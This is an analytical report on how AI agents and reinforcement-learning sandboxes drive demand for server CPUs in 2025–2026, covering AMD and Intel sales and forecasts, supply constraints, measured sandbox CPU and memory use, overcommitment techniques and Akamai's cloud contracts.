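Yan and colleagues found that in three of the four groups of Amazon's production runs, waiting for rollouts took 65 to 78% of an update step. But waiting for the first sandbox to start took at most 0.9% of the step, and waiting for a fresh test sandbox took 4.5 to 6.8%. Running the tests took 8 to 11% with one set of tests and 38% with two, so faster cores might help more there than faster sandbox starts. *LEGO-RL* (2026) similarly found that setup and tests take little time on average but are occasionally very slow.

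Amazon also tried keeping test sandboxes ready in advance. The median wait for one fell from about 6 seconds to 0.12, but total reserved CPU time rose 2.46-fold. If sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, the extra CPU time adds about 2.5 to 5.8% of the GPU cost, so training would have to speed up by a similar percentage to justify it. Excluding the first step, training steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but with only three pairs of runs, the true effect could have been between 38 seconds shorter and 21 seconds longer. Amazon now starts sandboxes on demand by default.

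## The server processor market in 2026

Agents and training runs use sandboxes that run on server CPUs. AMD and Intel, the two main makers of these CPUs, had far higher data center revenue in 2026 than in 2025. Both companies credit AI, particularly agents, but they benefit when customers and investors believe this, so their sales figures are better evidence than their explanations.

### Sales from mid-2025 to late 2026

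AMD was linking CPU sales to agents as early as August 2025, when it told analysts on an earnings call that each token a GPU generates "triggers multiple CPU-intensive tasks". This is an exaggeration, because each token involves only a little CPU work. The heavy CPU work comes from tool calls, and a model usually generates many tokens before it makes one. AMD's data-center revenue grew only 14% in the quarter it was reporting.

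Growth rose to 22% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* (2025), and AMD (2026) reported 57% for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was more than double that of a year earlier, when growth had been 14%.

| Quarter | AMD's data-center revenue | Growth in a year | AMD's server CPU sales |
|---|---|---|---|
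| Q2 2025 | $3.2 billion | 14% | Record |
| Q3 2025 | $4.3 billion | 22% | Record |
| Q4 2025 | About $5.4 billion | – | Record |
| Q1 2026 | $5.8 billion | 57% | Up more than 50% |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | 107% | Up more than 70% |
| Q3 2026 | $8.5 billion | 97% | More than doubled |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is calculated from AMD's statement that revenue rose 7% in the following quarter. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

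The last column deserves the most attention because AMD's data-center revenue includes GPUs. GPU sales more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, which raised the total. That growth is measured against a quarter in which GPU sales were probably unusually weak, since US export controls on one of AMD's GPUs had led to $800 million in charges (AMD, 2026).

AMD's server CPU sales also met or beat its own forecasts. In August, AMD expected server revenue to grow by more than 80% in the second half of the year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the third quarter, its server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled. In November, AMD told analysts that server CPU revenue could double again in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

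Intel's revenue from data centers and AI rose 78% in the third quarter of 2026, to $7.3 billion, its fastest data-center growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). In late April, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had already described AI agents as a driver of demand, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2026).

AMD has been taking market share from Intel for years. By July 2026 it put its share of the data-center CPU market at 46% (Saleem, 2026, *AMD Says It Now Controls Nearly Half Of The Data Center CPU*). But the whole market grew quickly. Intel grew by 78% as well, so AMD's gains can't have come only from Intel.

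### AMD's forecasts for 2030

AMD raised its forecast for the server CPU market three times in nine months. The last column below shows the 2025 market size implied by each forecast, assuming five years of growth at the stated rate.

| Date | Growth per year | Market in 2030 | Implied market in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 18% | About $60 billion | $26 billion |
| May 2026 | More than 35% | More than $120 billion | $27 billion |
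| 23 July 2026 | 50% | $200 billion | $26 billion |
| 4 August 2026 | More than 50% | About $220 billion | $29 billion |

The July figures come from a keynote by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, reported by GamesBeat, and the August figures come from *AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). The starting point hardly changed, so almost all of the increase comes from a higher growth rate. At 50% a year, the market grows to 7.6 times its size in five years, compared with 2.3 times at 18%.

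On the May earnings call, AMD (2026) split the market into three parts:

- **General-purpose servers**, which run websites, databases and other ordinary software. Su expected this part to grow by a "low double-digit" percentage a year.
- **Head nodes**, AMD's name for the host CPUs that supply GPUs with work. Su said this part was also growing but was smaller.
- **CPUs for agents**, which she expected to provide most of the market's growth.

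These statements allow a rough estimate of how much of the forecast depends on AI. If the market was $27 billion in 2025, all of it general-purpose, and general-purpose sales grow by 12% a year, they would reach about $48 billion in 2030. That would leave about $70 billion for head nodes and agents in the May forecast and about $170 billion in the August one. If Su's expectation for general-purpose servers stayed the same, AMD more than doubled its estimate of AI's demand for CPUs in three months.

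Su said in May that AMD based its forecast on customers' long-term forecasts and its own analysis of workloads. Both are uncertain because CPU needs depend so much on how many sandboxes share a core. If more companies learn to share cores as heavily as DeepSeek does, the number of agents could grow much faster than CPU sales.

By the third quarter of 2026, AMD's and Intel's sales were growing faster than 50% a year, so recent results don't contradict the August forecast. But fast growth is much harder to sustain for five years than for one or two.

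### What limits supply

AMD has called supply tight but has said it can meet its growth targets, while Intel has said it failed to meet demand. Intel's CEO, Tan, attributes the shortfall to three production problems (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*).

Intel makes some of its newer chips with a process called Intel 3, whose yield (the share of chips that work) and cycle time (the time a batch takes to get through the factory) both still need to improve. A low yield means Intel gets fewer usable CPUs from the same factory, and a long cycle time delays any increase in output.

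Another constraint is packaging. Intel builds its recent Xeon server CPUs from several pieces of silicon, joined with a technology called EMIB. The pieces sit on a substrate, a small board that wires the chip to the rest of the server. Tan said the whole industry is short of the advanced substrates this requires. A factory can therefore have finished silicon that it can't assemble into CPUs.

The third is an accidental explosion in October that killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel and shut the plant. Tan expected the accident to reduce fourth-quarter shipments of server CPUs made on Intel's older 10-nanometer process.

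Intel raised $20 billion by selling shares in August and is spending it on more capacity. Its stock still fell by about 16% after the October results because its fourth-quarter forecast was weak, according to Martin (2026) in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*. The forecast was weak mainly because PC sales were falling.

AMD relies on other companies' factories. In May Su said AMD was working with suppliers to get more wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, and more capacity for the later steps of production. When an analyst asked in November whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su replied that it was working with suppliers on wafers, substrates, packaging and memory, and that she saw a good opportunity to increase supply.

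Memory is a separate constraint, because a server CPU is useless without it. Su said in May that AMD had secured enough memory to exceed its targets, and that it tries to make sure memory is available for every CPU it ships. She also said that data-center customers cared more about getting memory than about its price.

A memory shortage is a particular problem for companies that run agents, because sandboxes like Amazon's can use up a server's memory well before its CPU capacity. An operator whose servers run out of memory first gains nothing from extra cores unless it can also buy more memory.

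Memory prices have hurt PC sales much more than server sales. Intel expected its PC revenue to fall by 20% between the third and fourth quarters, and AMD is planning for a double-digit percentage decline in the number of PCs sold in 2027. Weaker PC sales might eventually increase the supply of server CPUs, if chip makers can shift production from PC chips to server chips. C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, said on AMD's May call that he assumed the company was already moving some silicon from PCs to data centers, but Su discussed only PC sales in her answer.

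The shortage doesn't affect all buyers equally. An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that he had not seen the shortages Intel describes. He suspected that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had received enough CPUs for the ordinary businesses he serves, while the largest cloud companies were trying to buy everything available.

### Prices

AMD has sold many more server CPUs, and their average price has risen. Su said in May that first-quarter growth came much more from the number of chips than from their prices. AMD was passing on some of its higher costs, but she expected volume to drive most of the growth for the rest of the year as well.

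Prices had a larger effect by the second quarter. Millward reports double-digit growth in the average selling price and even faster growth in unit sales. If these figures are for server CPUs, as a comment about core counts suggests, AMD's server CPU revenue growth of about 70% implies that the average price rose by 10 to 30% and unit sales by 30 to 55%.

AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, explained in May that each new generation of CPUs has more cores, which raises the average price. A higher average therefore doesn't mean that the same CPU costs that much more, and the price per core may have risen much less than the price per chip.

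### AMD's Venice and its competitors

AMD launched its sixth generation of EPYC server CPUs, called Venice, in July 2026. Slides by AMD (2026) list up to 512 threads per chip, compared with 384 threads on 192 cores in the previous generation, Turin. At two threads per core, as in Turin, the largest Venice has 256 cores. AMD estimates Venice is 1.8 times as fast as Turin on a standard test of general computing. Because Venice has only a third more threads, each thread would have to do about 35% more work in the same time to reach that speed.

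The slides divide the demand for CPUs into the same three parts as Su did in May, with the agent part labeled "sandboxes". AMD recommends CPUs with a high clock frequency for GPU servers, and CPUs with as many fast cores per watt as possible for sandboxes. The sandbox recommendation suits an operator with thousands of sessions open at once. But given the results of Adiletta and colleagues, a customer who cares most about the speed of a single coding agent might prefer a high clock frequency.

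AMD also designed a rack called Helion that contains only CPUs. It holds up to 144 Venice chips with nearly 74,000 threads. The training example in the previous section needs 16,384 vCPUs. At one thread per vCPU, 32 of these chips would be enough, or less than a quarter of the rack, provided there is enough memory.

Kovar reports that AMD began shipping Venice for revenue in the third quarter and expected the first systems from server makers in the fourth. Cloud companies plan to rent out Venice from early 2027. Most of AMD's growth in 2026 therefore came from older chips. In the first quarter, AMD was still selling many CPUs from the generation before Turin.

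By May, Meta had agreed to be a lead customer for Venice and for Verano, a related CPU designed for AI infrastructure. OpenAI chose Turin as the host CPU for its first custom AI chips. Anthropic has a partnership with AMD for up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs in AMD's Helios racks, which also contain Venice CPUs. Anthropic will therefore get some of its new CPUs in GPU racks, separately from those it rents from Akamai.

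AMD and Intel CPUs use the x86 instruction set, the basic commands they understand. A growing number of server CPUs use Arm's instruction set instead, and Arm now also sells its own CPU. Analysts on the May call asked Su repeatedly about this competition. She said that Arm had a place in data centers but that AMD offered a wider range of chips. She also said that large cloud companies that design their own CPUs still buy many from suppliers like AMD, since different workloads suit different chips. AMD claims, based on its own comparison, that Venice can do more than twice as much work per chip as the leading Arm-based CPUs for AI.

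### The claim of one CPU per GPU

In May, Su said that data centers used to have one CPU for every four or eight GPUs and were now getting closer to one for each GPU. She added that with enough agents there could even be more CPUs than GPUs, but that the ratio was "very hard to call exactly". TrendForce and other outlets repeated the claim, and it became a common way to describe how agents affect hardware.

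The claim is less precise than it sounds because CPUs differ so much in size.

| Arrangement | CPUs per GPU | CPU cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server | 1/4 | 14 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 1/2 | 36 |
| One 72-core Grace CPU per GPU | 1 | 72 |
| One 256-core Venice CPU per GPU | 1 | 256 |

The last two rows are both "one to one", but one has more than three times as many cores per GPU as the other. Even the lower figure is far above the roughly 4 to 8 cores per GPU that Amazon's coding agents needed in training. Agents that serve customers and less efficient software may both need more than that.

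A data center using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks could reach one CPU per GPU by making one rack in eight a CPU rack, without changing the GPU racks. Seven NVL72 racks and one of NVIDIA's separate CPU racks together have 508 CPUs and 504 GPUs.

By AMD's own figures, CPU spending barely rises between 2025 and 2030 relative to spending on AI accelerators, which are mostly GPUs. In August, AMD forecast that the accelerator market would reach $1.4 trillion in 2030. A CPU market of $220 billion would be about 16% of that. In 2025, the CPU market was about $27 billion, or 14% of the $200 billion that GamesBeat reports for accelerators.

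This is compatible with a big change inside AI data centers. Many of the CPUs sold in 2025 went into non-AI servers, and AMD expects that part of the market to grow slowly. Subtracting it from the 2030 total leaves about $170 billion for AI, or 12% of accelerator spending. The share in 2025 must have been well below 14%, but AMD's market totals don't show how far below.

Su also said that CPUs would take up a larger part of each gigawatt of computing that customers install, but that CPU sales would be "largely additive" to GPU sales. Both can be true if customers keep building more data centers. At a site with a fixed power supply, though, every extra rack of CPUs leaves less power for GPUs. Customers can avoid this by renting CPUs at another location.

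Ordinary businesses had not made this change by October 2026. The executive who spoke to Martin said his customers were not yet building data centers for agents that would need one CPU per GPU. But he expected them to run more AI models on their own premises, which would also require more CPUs.

### Agents and other sources of demand

In August, Su said that agents were still the smallest part of the server CPU market but the fastest-growing, and that they would become the largest within three to five years. The smallest of three parts can't be more than a third of the total, so CPUs for GPU servers and for ordinary software made up at least two-thirds of the market in mid-2026.

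Agents could still explain a large part of the growth if they used very few CPUs a year earlier. AMD's sales to cloud companies fit this explanation. Su named AI as the main reason those sales grew in the first quarter, and in November she said that cloud companies had added a lot of CPU capacity for agents. But AMD's three-part breakdown has to be partly an estimate, because a cloud company can rent the same server to a bank one month and to an AI company the next.

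Sales to other businesses are harder to explain with agents. They grew by more than 50% in the first quarter, more than 70% in the second and more than 100% in the third, much like sales to cloud companies. AMD's new customers included banks, retailers and health-care companies. If most such businesses aren't building for agents yet, many of them must be buying for other reasons. They may be replacing old servers, running other kinds of AI, or switching to AMD because Intel can't deliver. But the evidence that they aren't building for agents comes from one executive, and some of AMD's customers may be further along than his.

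Part of the shortage comes from weak supply. Intel's yield problems and the explosion in Israel would have reduced its output regardless of demand from AI agents. Intel is also short of CPUs made with an older production process, and it had little reason to expand the factories that make them if it expected sales of those products to decline. But supply problems alone can't explain the shortage, since Intel sold 78% more despite them.

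Buyers may also be ordering more than they need. When CPUs are scarce, a customer who needs 1,000 might order 1,500 in the hope of getting 1,000, or place the same order with two suppliers. Demand then looks larger than it is, and customers cancel some of the orders once supply improves. The executive's description of cloud companies that will take everything a supplier has is consistent with over-ordering, but equally consistent with companies needing that many CPUs.

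AMD's forecasts are exposed to this risk because they rely partly on what customers say they will buy. Su has tried to reassure analysts by saying that AMD knows which data centers its chips will go to, but in both May and November she was talking about GPUs. CPUs are easier to repurpose, so it is harder to tell whether a customer has a specific need for them.

AMD has a financial reason to emphasize CPUs. Hu said in May that growing server CPU sales raise the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, while its new MI450 GPUs have a lower margin than the company average. Intel has been raising money from investors to expand production and needs them to believe that demand will last. The companies' account of agents may still be right, but the sales figures on their own show that customers are buying many more CPUs and give little information about how they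 use them.

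## June to November 2026: how many cores running agents need

An operator can estimate how many cores its agents need from the number of open sessions and what happens in each one, although CPU sales don't show how much of the new capacity agents use. Several studies published between June and November 2026 differ by a factor of about 100 on how busy a session keeps its CPU, mostly because the agents studied were very different.

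### One hosted session

In a hosted session, the agent's tools run on the provider's servers. Many coding agents run on the programmer's own computer instead, where their tools use none of the provider's CPUs. A hosted session to fix the date bug described earlier would go like this:

1. The service creates a sandbox and reserves CPU and memory for it, for example 2 vCPUs and 8 GB.
2. The agent runs a burst of commands, such as a search followed by a build. CPU use jumps, sometimes to everything the sandbox has reserved.
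3. The sandbox waits a few seconds or more for the model to choose the next command. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, often dozens of times.
4. The agent reports back, and the sandbox waits for the programmer to read the answer or ask for something else. This can take minutes or hours.
5. The service closes the sandbox and frees the CPU and memory.

The reservation lasts from the first step to the last, but the CPU works mainly during the second step. The last step can also come late. Sreenivasa (2026) reports in *Held While Waiting* that Amazon's and Microsoft's agent platforms by default keep an unclosed session open until it has been idle for 15 minutes.

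### From sessions to cores

Three formulas turn sessions into CPU capacity:

live sessions = new sessions per second × seconds each session stays open

reserved vCPUs = live sessions × vCPUs per session

busy vCPUs = reserved vCPUs × busy share

For example, a service with a million live sessions and 2 vCPUs per session reserves 2 million vCPUs. If they are busy 1% of the time, only 20,000 are working at once on average. With one thread per vCPU, the service would reserve the capacity of about 3,900 of AMD's largest Venice chips and use the equivalent of about 39.

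The first formula shows why closing sessions matters. In a simulation by Sreenivasa, about 30 conversations start every second and last 33 seconds on average, so about 1,000 sessions are open at once. If nobody closes them, each stays open for another 15 minutes, and more than 28,000 are open at once, though the CPU work is the same.

### Measurements of the busy share

Sreenivasa, who works at Amazon Web Services but did this study independently, found the lowest busy share. The agents handled retail customers' requests in a public benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. At each step, an agent waited a median of about 2.7 seconds for the model and computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. The busy share is the computing time divided by the sum of the waiting and computing times. In milliseconds, the lowest estimate is 4.5 / (2,740 + 4.5), or about 0.2%, and the highest is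 38.9 / (2,590 + 38.9), or about 1.5%. A thousand sessions therefore keep about 2 to 15 cores busy. A direct test with a simulated model and up to 400 simultaneous sessions gave 3.8 to 9.3 cores per thousand sessions.

These agents ran no code themselves, because the benchmark carried out their tool calls. The result covers only the orchestrator's work, such as packing up the conversation and reading the model's reply, and doesn't measure the CPU time needed for builds and tests. It also depends on conversation length, because the orchestrator packs up the whole history at every step. The requests in the study had 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Extrapolating to 250,000 tokens, Sreenivasa estimates that each session would keep a core busy 9 to 17% of the time, which is one busy core for every 6 to 11 sessions. That share is probably too high, because the model would also take longer to reply.

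For coding agents, the production data from Chang and colleagues are more useful. They tested the ten applications mentioned earlier, which make up their AgentSysBench benchmark suite, and also analyzed 178,799 production sessions from a single day. Nearly four-fifths of the sessions belonged to a search agent, 35,037 to a coding agent and the rest to an office agent. The median coding session ran the model or tools for 20% of its duration. Most pauses lasted 1 to 10 minutes, but some lasted overnight, and the sandbox stayed allocated throughout.

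The 20% includes time when only the model was working, so the CPU's busy share must be much lower. In the coding tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues, average CPU use during a task was between 0.076 and 0.22 of a core. If a session with 2 vCPUs uses that much during the active 20% of its life and nothing otherwise, its busy share is roughly 0.8 to 2.2%. The 1% in the example is therefore plausible for coding agents with human users.

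Other agents spend much more of their time on tools. In the AgentSysBench tests, tools and their environments took over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a desktop computer, and 90% for one that does machine-learning research. The split also varied by type of request within Claude Code, where the model took up to 90% of the time for some types and tools took up to 84% for others.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, found that the CPU was idle more than 80% of the time in controlled runs of two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on programming and command-line tasks. During tool calls, it was idle less than 20% of the time. They measured this with Aries, a framework they built to record every step of an agent's work. The benchmark tasks had no pauses for a user, so the CPU would probably be idle for longer in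 a hosted session.

The team also collected data from over 100 production sandboxes at the Chinese company Ant Group. The data confirm that CPU use comes in spikes, but the published values are normalized, so they don't give the busy share. The data also have only one sample a minute, too few to show most of the detail in bursts that last a few seconds.

The highest figure comes from *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Berkeley. They recorded Claude Code working on scientific data analysis and simulations with Claude Sonnet 5.5, then replayed the sessions on one server. When every sandbox kept its full reservation, the server's CPUs were 23% busy on average over six hours. The reservations can't have exceeded the server's capacity, so the sandboxes used at least 23% of the CPU capacity they reserved. The tasks had no pauses for human input, and the researchers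 chose benchmarks with demanding tools.

| Agents | Basis | Busy vCPUs for a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, running no code | Sreenivasa | About 2,000–15,000 |
| Coding, with pauses for users | Estimate using Chang and colleagues' trace | 15,000–44,000 |
| Programming and command-line tasks, no pauses | Park and colleagues | Up to about 400,000 |
| Scientific computing, no pauses | Li and colleagues | 460,000 or more |

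The last two rows assume 2 vCPUs per session. A small number of demanding agents can account for much of a provider's CPU use. For example, if 5% of the million sessions did scientific work with a busy share of 23% and the rest did coding with a busy share of 1%, the scientific sessions would use 23,000 vCPUs and the coding sessions 19,000.

### A million cores beside a thousand GPUs

One system appears to need far more CPUs than any of these estimates suggest. Adiletta and colleagues describe a scheduler tested on "nearly one million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs". That would be about 1,000 cores per GPU, compared with 14 in a DGX H100.

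*SwarmX*, the original paper by Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), doesn't support this comparison. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh and the Chinese company Tencent, tested their scheduler on several separate services. One used 880 GPUs to run models that recognize and analyze content. Another used over a million CPU cores to convert videos between formats, a task that requires no GPU and that the paper calls "not AI-native". The cores were therefore not running tools for agents on those GPUs. The paper also gives the number of cores as one million in one place and several million in another.

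The scheduler is still relevant to CPU demand because it could let an operator either answer requests faster or buy less hardware. It predicts how long each request will take and how uncertain that prediction is, and uses both to choose a queue. In the video service, it reduced the 99th-percentile response time by 44 to 52%. On the GPUs, it allowed about twice as many requests within the same time limit. The researchers also report consistent gains for CPU-heavy agent tools, but give no figures.

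### Faster cores

Faster cores are another way to get more work from a server. In November, Adiletta and colleagues at Brown University tested how much they help coding agents. The team recorded a model's answers to 39 command-line tasks and replayed them on a desktop computer with eight fast Intel cores. They then subtracted the simulated model time to get the time spent on the CPU side.

For one agent, raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the median task only 1.154 times as fast. The task would have been 2.2 times as fast if the work had depended entirely on clock speed. The 1.154 figure comes from runs with slightly different thread settings. With the same settings at both speeds, the paper's medians give about 1.17.

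Amdahl's law suggests that roughly 24% of the time depended on clock speed. If a share *f* of the time shrinks in inverse proportion to clock speed and the rest stays the same, the speedup is 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/2.2), which equals 1.154 when *f* is about 0.24. The remaining time probably included waiting for disks, downloads and other programs, since the researchers counted everything except model time. Most of the gain came between 2.5 and 4.5 GHz.

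Giving one agent more cores helped even less. Going from one core to four sped up the median task by at most 5%, and going from four to eight made almost no difference. An operator could therefore reserve very little CPU for many coding sessions without slowing them much. More cores did help in tests by Chang and colleagues, who picked command-line tasks with compute-heavy code execution. Sandbox time fell as they increased the allocation from 8 cores to as many as 96.

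When eight agents ran at once, each with its own core, the higher clock speed made the median task 1.341 times as fast, which implies that almost half of the running time depended on the clock. But at 4.5 GHz, the median task took 13.4 seconds with eight agents and 11.1 with one, probably because the agents competed for the shared cache and memory.

These results come from one desktop chip and fairly light tasks, so they don't show which server CPU is best. They suggest that a provider can't halve its number of cores by using ones that run twice as fast. If most of a session is spent waiting, faster cores shorten only the rest.

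### Reservations that software could cut

If coding sessions compute only about 1% of the time, much of the demand for CPUs may come from sessions reserving cores they rarely use. Better software could then remove most of that demand, and companies that order CPUs based on current practice would buy far too many.

The simplest remedy is to overcommit cores, as DeepSeek does for training. Li and colleagues tested a more careful version on sandboxes for coding, performance tuning and scientific work. Their system completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservations did on the same server, and the calls ran about as fast. An operator with similar work could therefore use roughly a quarter to a tenth as many servers.

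A second option is to move a waiting session out of memory. Chang and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with a simple coding agent. The software offloaded the sandbox when a model call lasted longer than a set time, then restored it before the next command. Average memory use fell by a factor of 4.6, and tasks took at most 0.5% longer. Peak memory use fell by a factor of only 2.1, and the peak figure is a better guide to hardware savings because a server needs enough memory for its peaks. The test covered only waits for the model, and offloading during waits for users could save more because those are much longer.

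Frequent pausing can be expensive for a company that rents sandboxes. Park and colleagues applied Amazon's prices to their recorded sessions. Suspending each sandbox after every tool call cut the charge for running it by 65%, but the fees for saving and restoring its state raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. Without those fees, the total could fall to about a third of the cost of leaving it on. An operator with its own system for pausing sandboxes, such as Moonshot, may have much lower costs.

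Several sessions can also share one environment, meaning a virtual machine with its own memory. In Sreenivasa's simulation, 1,000 live customer-service sessions needed 1,008 environments when each had its own, but only 17 when up to 64 shared one. In the slowest 1% of steps, sharing added at most 40 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice after a 2.7-second wait for the model. But with 256 sessions per environment and the highest estimate of CPU use, steps queued for seconds.

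The factor of 59, like the factor of 28 from closing sessions promptly, is a saving for the customer, who pays for environments and can have only a limited number open. The provider saves less because it can already pack many idle virtual machines onto one server, so neither number is a good estimate of how many physical CPUs the industry could do without.

Caching search results has a smaller effect. In the search agent's production trace, Chang and colleagues found that 27% of distinct queries were repeated and accounted for 67.3% of all searches. Caching each result for ten minutes removed 35.2% of the redundant calls, or about 19% of all searches, and cut total search time by 19.3%. Search took 52% of an average session, so the cache might shorten sessions by roughly a tenth and reduce reservations accordingly. It would save little CPU work on the provider's servers, because the searches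 run elsewhere.

Where the provider puts its CPUs also affects how much it gains from them. In a document-retrieval application, the same researchers found that running the database and the program that prepares documents for it on one server cut average response time by a factor of 2.8 under light load and 4.5 under heavy load. When every component had its own server, data transfer took 67.5% of the time. An operator can more easily put a coding sandbox far from the GPUs because it mostly exchanges text with the model, but an agent that sends a screenshot at every step needs a better connection.

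### What limits sharing

The first limit is isolation, because an agent runs commands that a model chose, sometimes after reading text from strangers on the web. If sessions share an environment, a mistake or attack in one session can expose another customer's data or crash everyone's work. Amazon's and Microsoft's agent platforms therefore give each session its own environment, according to Sreenivasa's survey of nine platforms. Google's lets several requests share one if the agent's code supports it. The platforms that share environments by default are general-purpose ones.

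Isolation is a weaker argument for reserving separate cores, because two virtual machines can take turns on one core without seeing each other's files. Overcommitment depends on this. A provider needs a million separate sandboxes to isolate a million sessions, but isolation doesn't require 2 million vCPUs.

Memory is a more serious limit. A core can switch to another session in an instant, but a waiting session's programs and data have to stay in memory unless the operator moves them elsewhere and back. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the median sandbox's memory use peaked at 0.8 GB, far below the maximum of 28 GB. At 0.8 GB each, the million sessions in the example would need 800 TB. Servers with that much memory, at 4 GB per vCPU, would have 200,000 vCPUs, ten times the number that are busy.

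For given servers and sessions, a simple formula shows whether CPU or memory runs out first:

break-even busy share = memory per session ÷ (vCPUs per session × memory per vCPU)

In the example, this is 0.8 / (2 × 4) = 10%. The operator would run out of memory first when the busy share is below 10%, as with most coding sessions, and CPU first when it is above that, as with the scientific tasks.

| What determines the number of servers | vCPUs for a million sessions |
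|---|---|
| Full reservation of 2 vCPUs each | 2,000,000 |
| 0.8 GB of memory each | 200,000 |
| The same, with peak memory cut by a factor of 2.1 | 95,000 |
| CPU work alone, at a busy share of 1% | 20,000 |

The second row is fairly close to what DeepSeek achieves in training. At the peak density that Huang and colleagues report, a million sandboxes would need about 79,000 cores, or 158,000 vCPUs at two per core. The system has about 250 TB of memory for up to 380,000 sandboxes, or 0.66 GB each.

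To get near these numbers, an operator has to decide how many sandboxes to run on a server based on the memory they use, rather than the memory they request. *VenusRL* (2026), a paper on a training system, reports that admitting sandboxes by requested memory leaves nearly 90% of the physical memory unused. The same would happen in the example if each sandbox requested 8 GB and used 0.8 GB. But if the operator relies on actual use, a few sandboxes that start large builds at the same time can exhaust the server's memory.

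CPU bursts can coincide too, but this is unlikely to cause trouble if sessions are independent and busy 1% of the time. A server with 128 vCPUs and 512 GB of memory can hold 640 sessions of 0.8 GB each. On average, 6.4 of them are busy and use about 13 vCPUs. Even if 20 were busy at once, they would use only 40 vCPUs.

Heavier agents are much more likely to overload a server. Li and colleagues tried a simple form of overcommitment on the scientific tasks, in which the server accepted new sandboxes as long as measured CPU and memory use were below 80%. The sandboxes looked idle when they arrived, so the server accepted all of them within the first hour. They later all needed the CPU at the same time, and the server's CPUs ran at 100% for the next hour.

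Such overload can change an agent's results as well as its speed. In one benchmark, the agent tries to speed up a program by testing different versions and keeping the fastest. If other sandboxes take its cores during a test, the agent may reject a good version. Overcommitment changed the scores by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%, even when Li and colleagues rescored identical final programs.

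TideSand, the team's own system, avoids most of this by delaying a model's answer until the server has room to run the command in it. The delay affects the agent only as a slower model would. With TideSand, scores fell by 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 14%. The system generally starts a heavy command only if total CPU use would stay below 70% of capacity, so even a well-run server needs some spare cores.

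Sharing CPUs can slow agents down even before the CPUs are fully busy. Chang and colleagues ran eight sandboxes on 128 logical CPUs, first with 16 reserved for each sandbox and then with all 128 shared by all eight. The average task took 54 seconds with the reservations and 66 seconds without them. A provider that has promised predictable speed therefore has a reason to keep some reservations.

Sessions are also not fully independent, because many customers work during the same hours. If demand in the busiest hour is three times the daily average, the provider needs enough servers for that hour, and sharing them more efficiently doesn't remove the peak. The provider can fill quiet hours with work that can wait, such as training or evaluation, but only if it has enough of that work where the idle servers are.

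Finally, if better software cuts the CPUs needed per session by a factor of ten but the number of sessions grows tenfold, the provider needs as many CPUs as before. Falling model prices make such growth more likely. Li and colleagues compared models that pass at least half of a command-line benchmark. The cheapest of those released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest of those released in July 2026 cost $0.111. Amazon's price for a container's CPU and memory hardly changed.

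As a result, sandboxes can become a large part of an agent's cost. On another command-line benchmark, CPU and memory accounted for 16% of the total cost with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna. These shares are specific to demanding tasks. For customer-service agents, Sreenivasa puts all computing other than the model at a few percent of the model's cost. As the sandbox share rises, operators have more reason to use the software that reduces it, so sharing is likely to improve as the number of sessions grows.

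CPU demand could also rise without new sessions if people let agents work alone for longer. The median coding session in Chang and colleagues' trace was active for 20% of its life. If agents worked without pausing, the estimated busy share would rise fivefold, from 0.8–2.2% to about 4–11%. At the upper end, the million sessions would keep 220,000 vCPUs busy, and CPU would replace memory as the limit.

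## Akamai's contracts with AI companies, February 2025 to November 2026

Akamai, which will supply the CPUs, is best known for content delivery. It stores copies of its customers' web pages, videos and other files on servers close to the people who request them, so the files arrive quickly. Akamai (2026) reported having these servers in 4,400 locations in March 2026. The company also sells security services, such as protection against attacks on websites.

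Akamai entered cloud computing in 2022 by buying Linode, which rented virtual servers, mostly to software developers. Akamai's cloud infrastructure revenue was $95 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Raghunath, 2026, *Akamai Stock Jumps on $1.8 billion AI Deal with Anthropic*) and $99 million in the second (Riley, 2026, *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*), both about 40% higher than a year earlier. But cloud infrastructure brought in only 10% of Akamai's revenue in the third quarter, compared with 55% from security and 35% from delivery and other cloud applications (Lincoln, 2026, *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

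Akamai's cloud infrastructure business would need 29 years to earn the contract's $11.6 billion at its second-quarter rate. The contract is worth slightly more than all the Akamai shares held by outside investors in June 2025, which Akamai valued at $11.2 billion in its annual report.

### Contracts before September 2026

In February 2025, Akamai announced a multi-year contract worth over $100 million. Akamai (2025) called the customer "one of the world's largest technology companies" and didn't mention AI. The contract covered running clusters with Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across many servers, and distributing and securing the customer's traffic. Any large internet company might buy these services, so the contract is weak evidence of demand from AI.

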